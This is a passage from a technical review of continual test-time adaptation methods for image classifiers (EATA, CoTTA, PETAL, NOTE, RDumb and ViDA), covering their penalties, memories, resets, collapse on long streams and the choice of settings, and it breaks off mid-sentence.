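The penalty comes from elastic weight consolidation, but uses pseudo-labels instead of true labels. Before deployment, the source model labels a set of unlabelled images that resemble its training data. The importance $\omega_i$ of each parameter is its Fisher information, or average squared gradient, on those images. EATA computes these values once and uses them for every later shift. Niu and colleagues used 2,000 images, but results were stable with 300 or more. The penalty added 9.8 MB of memory, compared with the 5,675 MB that Tent needed.

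EATA is therefore not quite source-free. Maharana and colleagues list it among the methods that obtain a very small amount of source data. A developer who plans ahead can easily set aside 500 unlabelled images. Someone who receives only the finished model has to use a separate detector to pick source-like images out of the incoming stream, and the penalty will protect the wrong parameters if the detector selects unsuitable images.

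The two filters account for the gain on corrupted images. On severe Gaussian noise, the results were:

| Version | Error | Images used in updates |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 71.6% | 50,000 |
| With the entropy filter | 65.7% | 26,694 |
| With both filters | 65.0% | 19,121 |

Over all 15 corruptions, with the model reset before each, the average error was 57.4% for Tent, 51.9% for the two filters and 52.2% with the penalty added. The penalty therefore raised the error on corrupted images by 0.3 points, but accuracy on clean images was much higher with it than with the filters alone. When Niu and colleagues left out the resets, EATA's average error was 52.0%, so it did not need a signal that the corruption had changed.

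EATA also improved accuracy on a stream of 750,000 images that mixed all 15 corruptions at random. The source model classified 18.0% of them correctly, Tent 2.3% and EATA 26.6%. But when given one image at a time, both Tent and EATA without its penalty fell to 0.1% accuracy, the level of random guessing. Computing each update from the last 32 images raised Tent's accuracy to 28.1% and that of EATA without the penalty to 30.8%.

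EATA reduced computation time by less than the share of images it skipped, because it first has to make predictions for the whole batch to decide which images to use. It took 102 seconds on the Gaussian noise images, compared with 113 for Tent.

### CoTTA: an averaged teacher and random restoration

A month earlier, Wang and colleagues had introduced the continual setting and a method for it, CoTTA, in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*. Unlike Tent and EATA, CoTTA updates every weight in the network, so it can adapt more but can also forget more of what it learned in training.

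CoTTA keeps three versions of the network: the unchanged source model, a student that learns from each batch, and a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's. For each batch, it does the following:

1. The teacher predicts the classes, and these predictions are both CoTTA's output and the student's pseudo-labels.
2. The student takes one gradient step towards the pseudo-labels.
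3. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's.
4. Each of the student's weights returns to its source value with probability 0.01.

The teacher's update is

$$\theta'_{t+1} = \alpha\,\theta'_t + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{t+1}$$

where $\theta'$ are the teacher's weights and $\theta$ the student's. If $\alpha$ is 0.999, half of the teacher comes from the student's last 693 steps and half from before that, so a few bad updates barely change it.

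Training towards a teacher also slows the growth of false confidence, unlike entropy minimisation. If the student gives class $c$ the probability $\hat y_c$ and the teacher gives it $y'_c$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the student's score for that class is $\hat y_c - y'_c$. Suppose the student gives a class a probability of 90% and the teacher gives it only 60%. Entropy minimisation would push the student's probability above 90%, but training towards the teacher lowers it towards 60%. This can't stop false confidence from growing altogether, because the teacher gradually follows the student.

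CoTTA treats an image as unfamiliar if the source model's confidence falls below a threshold. For these images, it improves the pseudo-label by averaging the teacher's predictions over 32 copies altered by changes such as blur, noise, colour shifts and flips. Wang and colleagues added the threshold because averaging sometimes reduced accuracy on images close to the source domain. The rule depends on the source model becoming less confident when inputs shift, which is not guaranteed.

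The last step, random restoration, is the protection against forgetting. With a random mask $M$ that is 1 with probability $p$ for each weight and 0 otherwise, the student's weights become

$$W_{t+1} \leftarrow M \odot W_0 + (1-M) \odot W_{t+1}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies element by element. With $p = 0.01$, the chance that a weight goes 100 steps without restoration is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. At any time after the first few hundred steps, about 63% of the weights have therefore returned to their source values within the last 100 steps and moved only a little since.

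Wang and colleagues adapted a model to the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C one after another, at the highest severity. The table gives the average error and the errors on changed brightness (eleventh in the sequence) and JPEG compression (last).

| Method | Average | Brightness | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 43.5% | 9.3% | 30.3% |
| New statistics only | 20.4% | 8.4% | 27.3% |
| Tent, never reset | 20.7% | 12.2% | 24.9% |
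| Tent, reset at every change | 18.6% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| Averaged teacher | 18.3% | 9.4% | 19.9% |
| Averaged teacher and altered copies | 17.4% | 9.4% | 18.7% |
| CoTTA (with restoration) | 16.2% | 7.5% | 17.3% |

Without resets, Tent's entropy updates led to slightly higher error than updating the normalisation statistics alone. Each part of CoTTA lowered the average error. Restoration slightly raised the error on the second and third corruptions, when there was little drift to undo, and lowered it on every corruption after that.

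Wang and colleagues did not test the adapted model on clean images. Their results on the brightness corruption are the nearest substitute, because the source model already handles those images well. After ten other corruptions, Tent did worse on the brightness images than the source model. The averaged teacher did not fully fix this, even with altered copies, but restoration did. This fits the claim that restoration preserves source knowledge, although forgetting can't be separated from accumulated mistakes in the online score.

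The gap widened on longer and harder streams. On CIFAR-100-C, Tent's error averaged 60.9%, compared with 46.4% for the source model and 32.5% for CoTTA, and reached 90.4% on the last corruption. In another CIFAR-10-C test, the severity rose and fell gradually, and the corruption changed only when severity was lowest. The source model's error was only 24.8% on these milder shifts, but Tent's was 30.7% and CoTTA's was 10.4%. Tent probably failed because the gradual stream has 131 stages of 10,000 images instead of 15, which gives mistakes nearly nine times as long to build up.

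The length of the test stream may also explain an apparent conflict between results for Tent on ImageNet-C. Wang and colleagues found that Tent still worked there without resets, with an average error of 66.5% over ten orders of the corruptions, compared with 63.0% for CoTTA. In Niu and colleagues' test, Tent's accuracy fell to 0%. But that test used 50,000 images per corruption, so the first three corruptions alone took about 2,350 updates. The usual continual stream has 5,000 images per corruption, so at the same batch size the whole stream would take about 1,170 updates.

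### What each remedy protects

Suppose that errors in the training signal push a parameter in the same direction at every step. Under Tent, it can move any distance given enough time. EATA's penalty pulls harder the further the parameter moves, so a constant gradient $g$ from the entropy loss can move it only to

$$\theta_i - \theta_i^0 = -\frac{g}{2\beta\omega_i}$$

A parameter with very small $\omega_i$ can still travel far, but by the Fisher estimate it hardly affects predictions on the source.

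In CoTTA, a weight pushed by $d$ at every step is displaced by $(1-p)d/p$ on average, which is 99 steps' worth when $p = 0.01$. This limit is the same for every weight, whether or not performance on the source data depends on it, so random restoration acts on average like an equal penalty on all weights. It needs no source images and no estimate of which weights matter, but it also removes useful changes, including those that would not have hurt that performance.

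Restoration also removes changes that helped on earlier targets. Wang and colleagues adapted a SegFormer trained on clear-weather street images to fog, night, rain and snow in turn, with 400 images of each, and repeated the cycle ten times. The model updated after every image, so 1,200 updates separated one set of fog images from the next. At $p = 0.01$, about six weights in a million would go that long without being restored. The teacher retains a diminishing part of its earlier adaptation to fog, but the student has to adapt again almost from the beginning.

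Tan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, a follow-up by the team behind EATA, ran both methods on this task. The scores are mIoU, with the last column averaged over all conditions and rounds:

| Method | Fog, round 1 | Fog, round 10 | Night, round 1 | Night, round 10 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 69.1 | 69.1 | 40.3 | 40.3 | 56.7 |
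| Tent | 69.0 | 62.5 | 40.2 | 30.4 | 52.7 |
| CoTTA | 70.9 | 70.8 | 41.1 | 40.5 | 58.4 |
| EATA | 69.1 | 67.9 | 40.5 | 42.8 | 57.0 |

CoTTA held its small gain in fog but learned nothing lasting from ten visits to each condition, as expected from its restoration rate. EATA kept improving at night, but by the tenth round it was worse than the source model in fog, rain and snow, so its penalty had slowed the drift without stopping it.

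On ImageNet-C, Tan and colleagues used 50,000 images per corruption and never reset either method. This stream is ten times as long as the usual one, and here EATA did much better. The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-50 and for a vision transformer (ViT):

| Method | ResNet-50, average | ResNet-50, brightness | ViT, average | ViT, brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 17.9% | 58.7% | 39.8% | 73.3% |
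| CoTTA | 38.8% | 51.8% | 50.5% | 57.7% |
| EATA | 48.4% | 67.1% | 62.6% | 77.4% |

CoTTA more than doubled the ResNet's average accuracy, but on the brightness images it scored 7 points below the source model with the ResNet and 16 points below with the transformer. These images are nearly clean, so a model that had kept its source knowledge should not do worse on them than the source model. Tan and colleagues had an interest in EATA's success and may have tuned CoTTA less carefully. However, *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2023), an independent comparison, also found that EATA had the highest average accuracy, both for single corruptions and for continual streams. On CIFAR-100-C, though, CoTTA started slowly and overtook the other methods late in the stream.

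Neither remedy kept the model's confidence reliable. Tan and colleagues measured expected calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. On the ImageNet-C stream with the ResNet-50, the gap was 2.7 points with new normalisation statistics alone, 14.3 with EATA and 29.3 with CoTTA.

They traced EATA's overconfidence to entropy minimisation, which raises confidence even on images too damaged to identify. Their revised method, EATA-C, mainly trains the network to keep its predictions the same when some of its layers are randomly switched off. It also lowers confidence on images where the full and reduced networks predict different classes. These changes cut the gap to 5.7 points and raised average accuracy slightly, to 49.5%. EATA-C kept the Fisher penalty and both filters. On the street scenes it averaged 61.6 mIoU, and its night score rose from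 44.3 in the first round to 48.7 in the tenth.

### PETAL: choosing which weights to restore

CoTTA restores weights without regard to what they do. Brahma and Rai (2022), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Lifelong Test-Time Adaptation*, proposed choosing which weights to restore by their importance. Their method, PETAL, keeps CoTTA's teacher and altered copies, and adds a penalty derived from treating the source weights as uncertain.

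To build the penalty, the developer trains the source model for a few more passes over the source data and records how each weight varies. The records give a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$ for each weight, and adaptation then maximises

$$-\,a\sum_i \frac{(\theta_i - \mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2} \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(y'_m, \hat y_m)$$

up to a constant. Here $H$ is the cross-entropy between the teacher's and the student's predictions on the $M$ images in a batch, and $a$ sets the strength of the penalty. Weights that hardly varied during the extra training get the strongest pull back towards the source. Without the first term and with random restoration, the method reduces to CoTTA.

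PETAL then computes the squared gradient of this objective for every weight on the current batch, and restores the 3% of weights where it is lowest (0.3% on ImageNet-C). EATA also uses squared gradients, but it computes them on source-like images to find weights to hold in place, while PETAL computes them on target images to find weights that matter little to the current target. Restoring those weights does little harm on the current target and can undo changes left over from earlier domains. But a weight that matters to both the source and the current target may never be restored, whereas random restoration eventually reaches every weight.

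On the CIFAR-10-C stream, the average errors were:

| Method | Restoration | Error |
|---|---|---|
| CoTTA | Random, 1% | 16.29% |
| PETAL | None | 16.37% |
| PETAL | Random, 1% | 16.16% |
| PETAL | Random, 3% | 16.51% |
| PETAL | Least important 3% | 15.95% |

Restoring 3% of the weights at random was worse than restoring none, while restoring the least important 3% helped. So importance identifies weights that are safe to restore. But restoration improved PETAL by only 0.4 points, compared with 1.2 points in Wang and colleagues' test of CoTTA, probably because PETAL's penalty already prevents much of the same drift. On ImageNet-C, PETAL's error was 62.7% and CoTTA's 63.2%.

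CoTTA works on any finished network, but PETAL needs the source data for its extra training, which took about 20 minutes for CIFAR-10 and five hours for ImageNet. Brahma and Rai describe their restoration as a remedy for forgetting, but like Wang and colleagues they reported only online scores on the target data.

### Shift-agnostic weight regularisation: a limit on speed

In *Improving Test-Time Adaptation via Shift-agnostic Weight Regularization and Nearest Source Prototypes* (2022), Choi, Yang and colleagues asked instead how to update a whole network quickly without ruining it. They let some layers change more than others, depending on how sensitive each layer is to a shift in the inputs.

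They estimate this before deployment from about 1,000 labelled source images. They make a copy of each image and change its colours or blur it to simulate a real shift. For each layer $l$, they compute the gradient of the class loss on the original and on the copy, then average the cosine similarity between the two gradients to get $s_l$. They rescale these similarities to run from 0 to 1 across the layers and square them to get each layer's penalty $w_l$. If three layers have similarities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, their penalties are 0, 0.25 and 1. The first layer can change freely, because the shift alters what it should learn. The third is "shift-agnostic", so the penalty limits how much it changes.

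The term added to the loss is

$$\lambda \sum_l w_l\, \lVert \theta_l - \theta_l^* \rVert^2$$

This penalty term resembles EATA's, but $\theta_l^*$ holds the layer's weights from the previous update rather than from the source model. It therefore limits how fast a layer changes, but not how far it can move from its source weights. A layer that moves 0.001 in the same direction at every step is 1 away from its source value after 1,000 steps.

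The penalty worked well for quick adaptation. On CIFAR-100-C, Choi and colleagues updated all the weights of a ResNet-50 with an entropy and diversity loss like SHOT's. At a learning rate of 0.001, the error was 75.7% without the penalty and 37.8% with it. Lowering the rate to 0.0001 also prevented most of the damage, giving an error of 39.4%, so the penalty mainly made it safe to use a higher learning rate. A second loss, which pulls target features towards the average source features of the nearest class, reduced the error to 35.7%.

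Choi and colleagues also tried fixing $\theta_l^*$ at the source weights, which anchors the model to those weights instead of only limiting how fast it changes. Error rose by 0.5 to 2.6 points across all five combinations of network and dataset, with the largest increase on CIFAR-10-C, from 15.7% to 18.3%. They concluded that an anchor keeps the model from adapting fully. But their scores for Tent match those of Tent restarted for every corruption, which indicates that they adapted to one corruption at a time. Models drift little on streams that short, so the results reflect how much an anchor hinders adaptation but little of its benefit in preventing drift.

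## 2022 to 2024: long streams show adapted models failing

Early tests on ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C mostly used shuffled images and presented one corruption at a time. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers built streams without these simplifications and made some of them much longer. On many of the new streams, adapted models were less accurate than the source models.

### Streams with similar images close together

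In *NOTE*, Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022) tested adaptation on streams where images of the same class tend to arrive together, as in video from a moving car. Existing methods made many more errors on these streams than on shuffled images.

Gong and colleagues give two reasons. A batch dominated by one class gives misleading normalisation statistics, as in the toy problem, and biases the updates from entropy minimisation. Their method, NOTE, changes both the normalisation and how images are chosen for updates.

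NOTE normalises each image separately, starting from the source statistics. Let $\bar\mu$ and $\bar\sigma^2$ be a channel's source mean and variance, and $\tilde\mu$ its mean over the $L$ positions in one image. NOTE treats small differences between $\tilde\mu$ and $\bar\mu$ as chance and corrects only for the excess:

$$\mu = \bar\mu + \psi\!\left(\tilde\mu - \bar\mu;\ \frac{\alpha\bar\sigma}{\sqrt{L}}\right), \qquad \psi(d;\lambda) = \operatorname{sign}(d)\,\max(|d|-\lambda,\,0)$$

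Gong and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 4, which gives a tolerance of 0.5 for a channel with source mean 0, variance 1 and 64 positions. NOTE normalises an image with a mean of 0.3 using the source mean, and an image with a mean of 1.5 using 1.0. It corrects the variance in a similar way. The other images in the batch have no effect, so NOTE can classify one image at a time.

NOTE updates the model using a memory of 64 images, which it balances by predicted class. Once the memory is full, a new image from a less common class replaces a random image from the most common one. A new image from the most common class replaces a stored image of that class with probability $m/n$, where $m$ is the number of images of that class in memory and $n$ is the number of times the model has predicted the class. If the memory holds 40 "car" images and the model has predicted "car" 400 times, the probability is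 10%.

This balancing works only as well as the predictions it relies on. In the toy problem, re-centring on a source stream with 90% of its inputs in the upper class gave an error of 38.2%. If the inputs are first balanced using the source model's predicted classes, the threshold moves only to 0.23 and the error is 21.0%. But if the model relabels and rebalances the inputs after each threshold change, the threshold rises to 0.66 and the error to 33.6%.

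On correlated CIFAR-10-C streams, NOTE had an error of 21.1%, about 15 points lower than the best earlier method in the comparison. On shuffled images, its error was 17.6%, compared with 17.8% for CoTTA. However, Gong and colleagues put NOTE's normalisation layers into the network before source training, so their results don't show how well NOTE would work on a network already trained without them.

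### Small and mixed batches

*Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* introduced another method, SAR, for small, mixed or skewed batches. SAR protects the model by filtering out unreliable images, looking for weights where the loss is flat, and resetting the model when necessary (summarised in Cygert, Sójka and colleagues, 2024, *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*).

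To find flat regions, SAR minimises the worst entropy near the current weights:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert \le \rho} E(\theta+\epsilon)$$

The method first moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises entropy fastest. It computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. In a flat region, a bad update from one misleading image should change the loss less. A reset restores the source weights when the model becomes extremely confident, which can be a sign of collapse.

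### Which images to keep in memory

RoTTA, which Yuan, Xie and Li introduced in 2023, is a method for streams where the corruption changes and the classes are skewed at the same time. Like NOTE, it keeps a memory balanced by predicted class. Alhuwaider, Alsaedy and colleagues (2026), in *GoTTA be Diverse*, explain that it also prefers recent and confident images. They use a score in the same style to decide which images to remove:

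$$\lambda_t\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-a/N}} + \lambda_u\,\frac{u}{\ln C}$$

Here $a$ is the image's age in the memory, $N$ is the memory's size, $u$ is the prediction entropy and $C$ is the number of classes. Images with higher scores are removed first. With both weights set to 1, ageing can add at most 0.5 to the score and uncertainty at most 1.

NOTE and RoTTA each combine a memory with other changes, so their results don't show how much the memory contributes. Alhuwaider and colleagues therefore tested different memories with the same adaptation methods. They also proposed keeping diverse images in the memory. One of their rules rejects a new image if its predicted probabilities nearly match those of a stored image in the same predicted class.

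The table gives accuracy on a skewed CIFAR-10-C stream with changing corruptions, for a model that adapts only its normalisation statistics. The source model scored 56.5%.

| Images used for the statistics | 8 stored | 16 stored | 32 stored | 64 stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the stream so far | 30.6% | 37.7% | 50.5% | 64.9% |
| Most recent images | – | – | 72.6% | 76.1% |
| NOTE's memory | 62.9% | 67.8% | 72.5% | 76.6% |
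| RoTTA's memory | 51.8% | 62.6% | 71.5% | 75.5% |
| Diverse images | 52.4% | 67.1% | 76.1% | 76.5% |

Without a memory, accuracy was 24.8%. Keeping the latest 32 images raised it to 72.6%, so most of the gain did not require balanced classes or diversity. The random sample probably did worse because it included images from earlier corruptions. Diversity added 3.5 points with 32 images but nothing with 64. With eight images, the diverse memory scored 10 points lower than NOTE's, although a version that regularly relabelled the stored images reached 64.0%, slightly higher than NOTE's.

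The methods developed for shuffled streams (Tent, EATA, SAR and CoTTA) all scored about 25% or less, whichever memory they used. SAR was at a disadvantage here because the network used batch normalisation, which is less stable on skewed streams.

On ImageNet-C, where 64 stored images had to cover 1,000 classes, RoTTA reached 38.65% accuracy both with its own memory and with Alhuwaider and colleagues' best diversity rule. On video clips, where neighbouring frames are often nearly identical, diversity raised RoTTA's accuracy from 24.2% to 34.2%.

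### RDumb and a stream of 7.5 million images

In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) suspected that existing streams were too short to reveal slow failures. The longest standard stream for ImageNet-C had 750,000 images. Its corruptions also varied widely in difficulty, so a drop in accuracy could come from harder images or from a deteriorating model.

They built a new stream, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), in which two corruptions overlap and one gradually replaces the other:

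1. They divided the severity of each ImageNet-C corruption into steps of 0.25, from 0 to 5.
2. For every pair of corruptions and severities, they measured a ResNet-50's accuracy on 5,000 images. This required more than 463 million corrupted images.
3. They used these measurements to plan each transition. A transition might start with motion blur alone. Each step then weakens the blur or strengthens Gaussian noise by 0.25, until only the noise remains. The chosen path keeps the source model's accuracy as close as possible to a target of 34%, 17% or 2%.
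4. At each step, they drew 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images from the ImageNet validation set, cropped and flipped them at random, and applied the two corruptions.

Three difficulties, three speeds and three orderings of the corruptions make 27 streams of 7.5 million images each. With batches of 64, a model makes about 117,000 updates per stream. At medium difficulty and speed, each transition from one corruption to the next takes about 68,000 images, so a stream contains about 110 transitions. The source model's accuracy stays almost constant throughout, so if an adapted model gets steadily worse, its updates are the cause.

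Press and colleagues compared existing methods with a very simple one, also called RDumb. It uses EATA's entropy loss and both of its filters but drops its penalty. Every 1,000 updates, it resets all the weights to their source values. The average accuracies for a ResNet-50 were:

| Method | 750,000-image stream | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
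| New statistics only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| EATA without its penalty | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Three other methods, RPL, SLR and CPL, also fell below the source model on all three versions of CCC. CoTTA, and EATA without its penalty, had looked safe on the shorter stream. A model that updated only its normalisation statistics never fell below the source model, presumably because it makes no lasting changes that could accumulate.

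The last three rows use the same entropy loss with different protections. On the medium streams, accuracy was 1.1% with no protection, 35.4% with EATA's penalty and 38.9% with resets. The comparison is slightly unfair to EATA because Press and colleagues did not allow the use of clean images, so they computed the Fisher values from the first 2,000 images of the stream. The penalty may therefore have protected the wrong weights.

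CoTTA's random restoration was also weaker than in its CIFAR tests, resetting 0.1% of the weights to their source values at each step instead of 1%. A steadily drifting weight could therefore move about ten times as far before being reset.

EATA's penalty did not stop every network from doing worse than it did without adaptation. With a vision transformer on the medium streams, EATA scored 38.5%, compared with 42.0% for the source model and 50.2% for RDumb. Strengthening the penalty made EATA worse. RDumb also scored below the source model in one case, when a Swin transformer on the hard streams scored 8.0% with RDumb and 9.3% without adaptation.

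Resets sacrifice little accuracy because the model adapts quickly. In tests on four corruptions outside the standard 15, accuracy with EATA's loss peaked after about 200 updates, then fell more slowly than it had risen. Press and colleagues used the same corruptions to choose the reset interval. Accuracy was 42.1% with resets every 125 updates, 46.7% with every 1,000 and 46.4% with every 2,000, so the interval hardly mattered once it was long enough.

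*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) shows that accuracy drops sharply after each reset, which an average over millions of images hides. It also reports long-run failures on ImageNet-R and DomainNet, whose shifts are not corruptions, even in newer methods that use averaged teachers. The drops after resets led Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, and others to design methods that reset only when needed.

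### How a model collapses

Press and colleagues call any model that falls below its source model "collapsed". In the narrower sense, a collapsed model assigns almost every input to a few classes. A model trained by entropy minimisation can reach that state as follows:

1. The shift causes errors, and the model predicts some classes too often.
2. An update makes the current predictions more confident by changing scales and shifts that all images share. The classes predicted too often have the most influence on those changes.
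3. Some images from other classes cross into the favoured classes, so the next update favours them even more.
4. As confidence rises, the wrong predictions can pass filters that exclude only uncertain images.
5. Eventually the model confidently assigns nearly everything to the same few classes. Entropy is then close to zero and so is its gradient, which leaves almost nothing to move the model back.

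Press and colleagues reproduced a related failure in a two-input model consisting of a batch-normalisation layer and a linear classifier. They rotated the data slightly, added noise mostly perpendicular to the difference between the classes, and adapted only the two normalisation scales. Changing the ratio of these scales rotates the direction along which the model separates the classes.

Adaptation reached a direction with high accuracy and stayed there when the noise was moderate, but when the noise was stronger, it moved past the accurate direction towards one with lower entropy and low accuracy. The scores were more spread out along the noisy direction, which made the predictions more confident even though the noise carried little information about the class.

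The weights also grew without limit in this small model and in a ResNet-50. But in the ResNet the growth became obvious only after accuracy had fallen, so it would be a late warning of failure. Press and colleagues conclude that penalising the weights is not enough to prevent collapse. EATA's results with the transformer support this, although its penalty did prevent the ResNet-50 from collapsing.

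The number of classes or the type of image may matter too. On CIFAR-10-C, Tent did not collapse even after 100 million images.

### Why lowering entropy helps at first

Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *The Entropy Enigma*, asked why a procedure that eventually ruins a model improves it first. The usual explanation was that confident predictions are mostly right, so reinforcing them trains the model on mostly correct labels. To test this, they used Tent to adapt a model to images with moderate Gaussian noise, after removing every image that the source model classified correctly, and measured accuracy on a separate set of images.

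The model initially misclassified every image left in the adaptation set, but Tent still raised accuracy on the separate set by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 points with the full adaptation set. Accuracy still rose by 7.9 points without any image whose true class was among the model's top ten guesses. Tent's early success therefore does not depend on starting with correct predictions.

They base their explanation on the model's features. They ran Tent for up to 50,000 updates on many sets of corrupted images and measured the silhouette score and "shift distance" for 16 groups of ImageNet classes. The silhouette score measures how close images are to their own cluster compared with the nearest other cluster. The shift distance is the average distance between the clusters and the classes' mean features on clean images.

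Clusters became tighter in more than 98% of cases, whether accuracy was rising or falling. While accuracy rose, the clusters stayed near the clean features, and accuracy gains tended to be larger when the clusters were tighter (a correlation of 0.70). Later, the clusters moved away from the clean features, and accuracy tended to fall more when they moved farther (a correlation of −0.79).

This makes sense because Tent does not change the final classifier. Suppose images of mugs form a loose cluster near where clean mug images used to be. Pulling them together can move stray images onto the right side of the classifier's boundary. If the whole cluster then moves across that boundary, the model confidently mislabels all of the mugs. The correlations alone don't prove that this movement causes the losses, but they explain why a developer can't use low entropy or tight clusters to decide when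 to stop.

The distance from the clean features would be a better signal, but measuring it requires source data. Press and colleagues instead counted how many of 1,000 images changed class during 1,000 updates, giving more weight to predictions that had been confident. More images change class when the source model's clusters are poor. They converted this weighted count into an estimate of the source model's accuracy, using a curve fitted on labelled images from other shifts. Across 23 datasets, the estimates were off by 5.75 points on average and 21.6 points at most.

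### Settings chosen with labels

Every method has settings, such as its learning rate, that somebody must choose before deployment. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) compared ten methods on a common benchmark and, as Cygert and colleagues point out, chose their settings by checking accuracy on the target labels. This shows the best a method could achieve, but a deployed model has no such labels. It also favours methods with more settings, because trying more combinations makes it more likely that one will suit the test.

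Cygert and colleagues tried at least eight combinations of settings for each adjustable method and chose among them in several ways. On ImageNet-C, where the source model scored 18.0%, the accuracies were:

| How the settings were chosen | Tent | EATA | SAR | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All target labels | 31.4% | 36.0% | 31.3% | 25.0% |
| 100 target labels | 30.3% | 32.3% | 30.9% | 23.6% |
| Accuracy on source images after adaptation | 28.0% | 28.9% | 27.1% | 24.2% |
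| Accuracy on another dataset | 31.1% | 14.6% | 28.7% | 23.9% |
| Lowest entropy | 1.5% | 2.0% | 8.4% | 22.6% |

EATA was the best method when settings were chosen using all the labels, but it did worse than the source model when its settings came from another dataset. Choosing settings by lowest entropy worked very badly for Tent, EATA and SAR, because collapsed models have the lowest entropy. MEMO, which resets after every image, was the least sensitive to how settings were chosen, but about ten times slower.

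In most of the tests, 100 labelled target images were enough to choose settings that scored within a point of the best. A developer who can label that many would probably gain more from them than from a newer adaptation method. Even the best settings did not always make adaptation worthwhile. On DomainNet-126, a collection of objects in four styles, the unadapted source model scored 54.7%, while Tent scored 52.2% and EATA 54.4% with their best settings.

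Settings were harder to choose for longer streams. When Cygert and colleagues repeated CIFAR-100-C ten times, Tent scored 60.4% with the best settings and 28.7% with settings chosen on another dataset. Press and colleagues had a similar problem when they tuned EATA for *RDumb*. On a shorter stream of other corruptions, EATA scored 47.1% with a weak penalty and 44.0% with the original one. But on the hard CCC streams, it scored only 3.8% with the weak penalty and 8.7% with the original. Settings that adapt quickly do better in a short trial, which may end before the damage appears.

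*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) had already recommended choosing settings on corruptions not used for testing and comparing new methods with well-tuned simple ones. Computing time can also change how methods rank. *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation* uses streams that deliver images at a constant speed, so slow methods fall behind. In that test, SHOT (2020) beat SAR (2023).

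### Forgetting or accumulated mistakes

The falls in accuracy on CCC are evidence of error accumulation, because the adapted models became worse at classifying inputs that stayed about equally hard for the source model. Press and colleagues did not test frozen copies of the adapted models on clean images, so their scores do not measure forgetting directly. For example, EATA with a ResNet-50 stayed more accurate than the source model on CCC, but it could still have lost accuracy on clean images.

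Cygert and colleagues measured source accuracy after adaptation. Of the signals they tried that need no target labels, it was the only one that clearly separated collapsed models from usable ones, though it does require labelled source images. Models that had collapsed on the target had therefore also lost much of their source accuracy. This fits Niu and colleagues' earlier result, in which Tent's accuracy on clean images fell to 0%. Forgetting thus accompanies severe error accumulation, although it can also occur alone, as in the toy problem.

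Cygert and colleagues also argue that forgetting remains a problem, on the grounds that MEMO, the method that resets the model after every image, was the least sensitive to its settings. But resetting also removes accumulated mistakes, so this result cannot show whether forgetting or those mistakes made the other methods more sensitive.

RDumb restores the source model exactly at every reset and discards everything it has learned about earlier targets. Its success on CCC suggests that the other methods retained little of value from those targets. They could have used such knowledge, since about 110 transitions among 15 corruptions bring each corruption back several times. A method that retained useful knowledge without also retaining its mistakes might still do better than RDumb.

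Maharana and colleagues define continual test-time adaptation as allowing no resets, which excludes RDumb. That restriction helps researchers study what a model can retain, but a developer who has stored the source weights has no practical reason to follow it.

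## 2023 to 2026: separate parts for shared and domain-specific knowledge

In the one-threshold toy problem, giving each domain its own threshold removed the trade-off. From 2023, researchers tried similar arrangements in large networks, intending some parameters to hold knowledge shared across domains and others to hold knowledge specific to each domain.

Most of these methods freeze the source weights and train small added modules called adapters. An early example is EcoTTA (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2023). According to Maharana and colleagues, it saves memory by attaching a small network to each block of the source model and training only those networks. It minimises entropy on confident predictions and penalises each block's output for moving away from the frozen block's output.

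Removing EcoTTA's added networks recovers the source model exactly. But while attached, these networks can change the predictions for any image, including clear-weather ones, so freezing the source weights makes forgetting reversible but doesn't prevent it. EcoTTA also stores everything it learns in the same added parameters, so adapting to night can still overwrite what it learned in fog.

### ViDA: a low-rank and a high-rank adapter

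*ViDA* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) placed two adapters beside layers of the source model. Each adapter uses an $r \times d$ matrix $A$ to compress the layer's input $f$, a list of $d$ numbers, into $r$ numbers, then a $d \times r$ matrix $B$ to expand the result back to $d$. Its output is $BAf$.

The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the adapter can move the features in. Liu and colleagues use a rank of 1 for one adapter and 128 for the other. A rank-1 adapter can only add more or less of one fixed vector. In a vision transformer with $d = 768$, it has 1,536 parameters. The "high-rank" adapter has 196,608 but is still much narrower than the layer beside it.

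The combined output is

$$f_f = f_o + \lambda_h f_h + \lambda_l f_l$$

where $f_o$ is the output of the frozen layer, $f_h$ and $f_l$ are the outputs of the high-rank and low-rank adapters, and the two $\lambda$s are their weights.

Liu and colleagues expect the low-rank adapter to learn domain-shared knowledge because it has too few parameters to fit the details of any one domain. They expect the high-rank adapter, which has enough parameters to fit those details, to learn domain-specific knowledge. Maharana and colleagues mistakenly reverse these roles in their survey. Both adapters learn from the pseudo-labels of an averaged teacher, as in CoTTA.

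The weights depend on how uncertain the model is about each image. The model makes $m$ predictions $p_i$ with different random parts of its linear layers switched off. With $\mu$ as the average prediction, the uncertainty is

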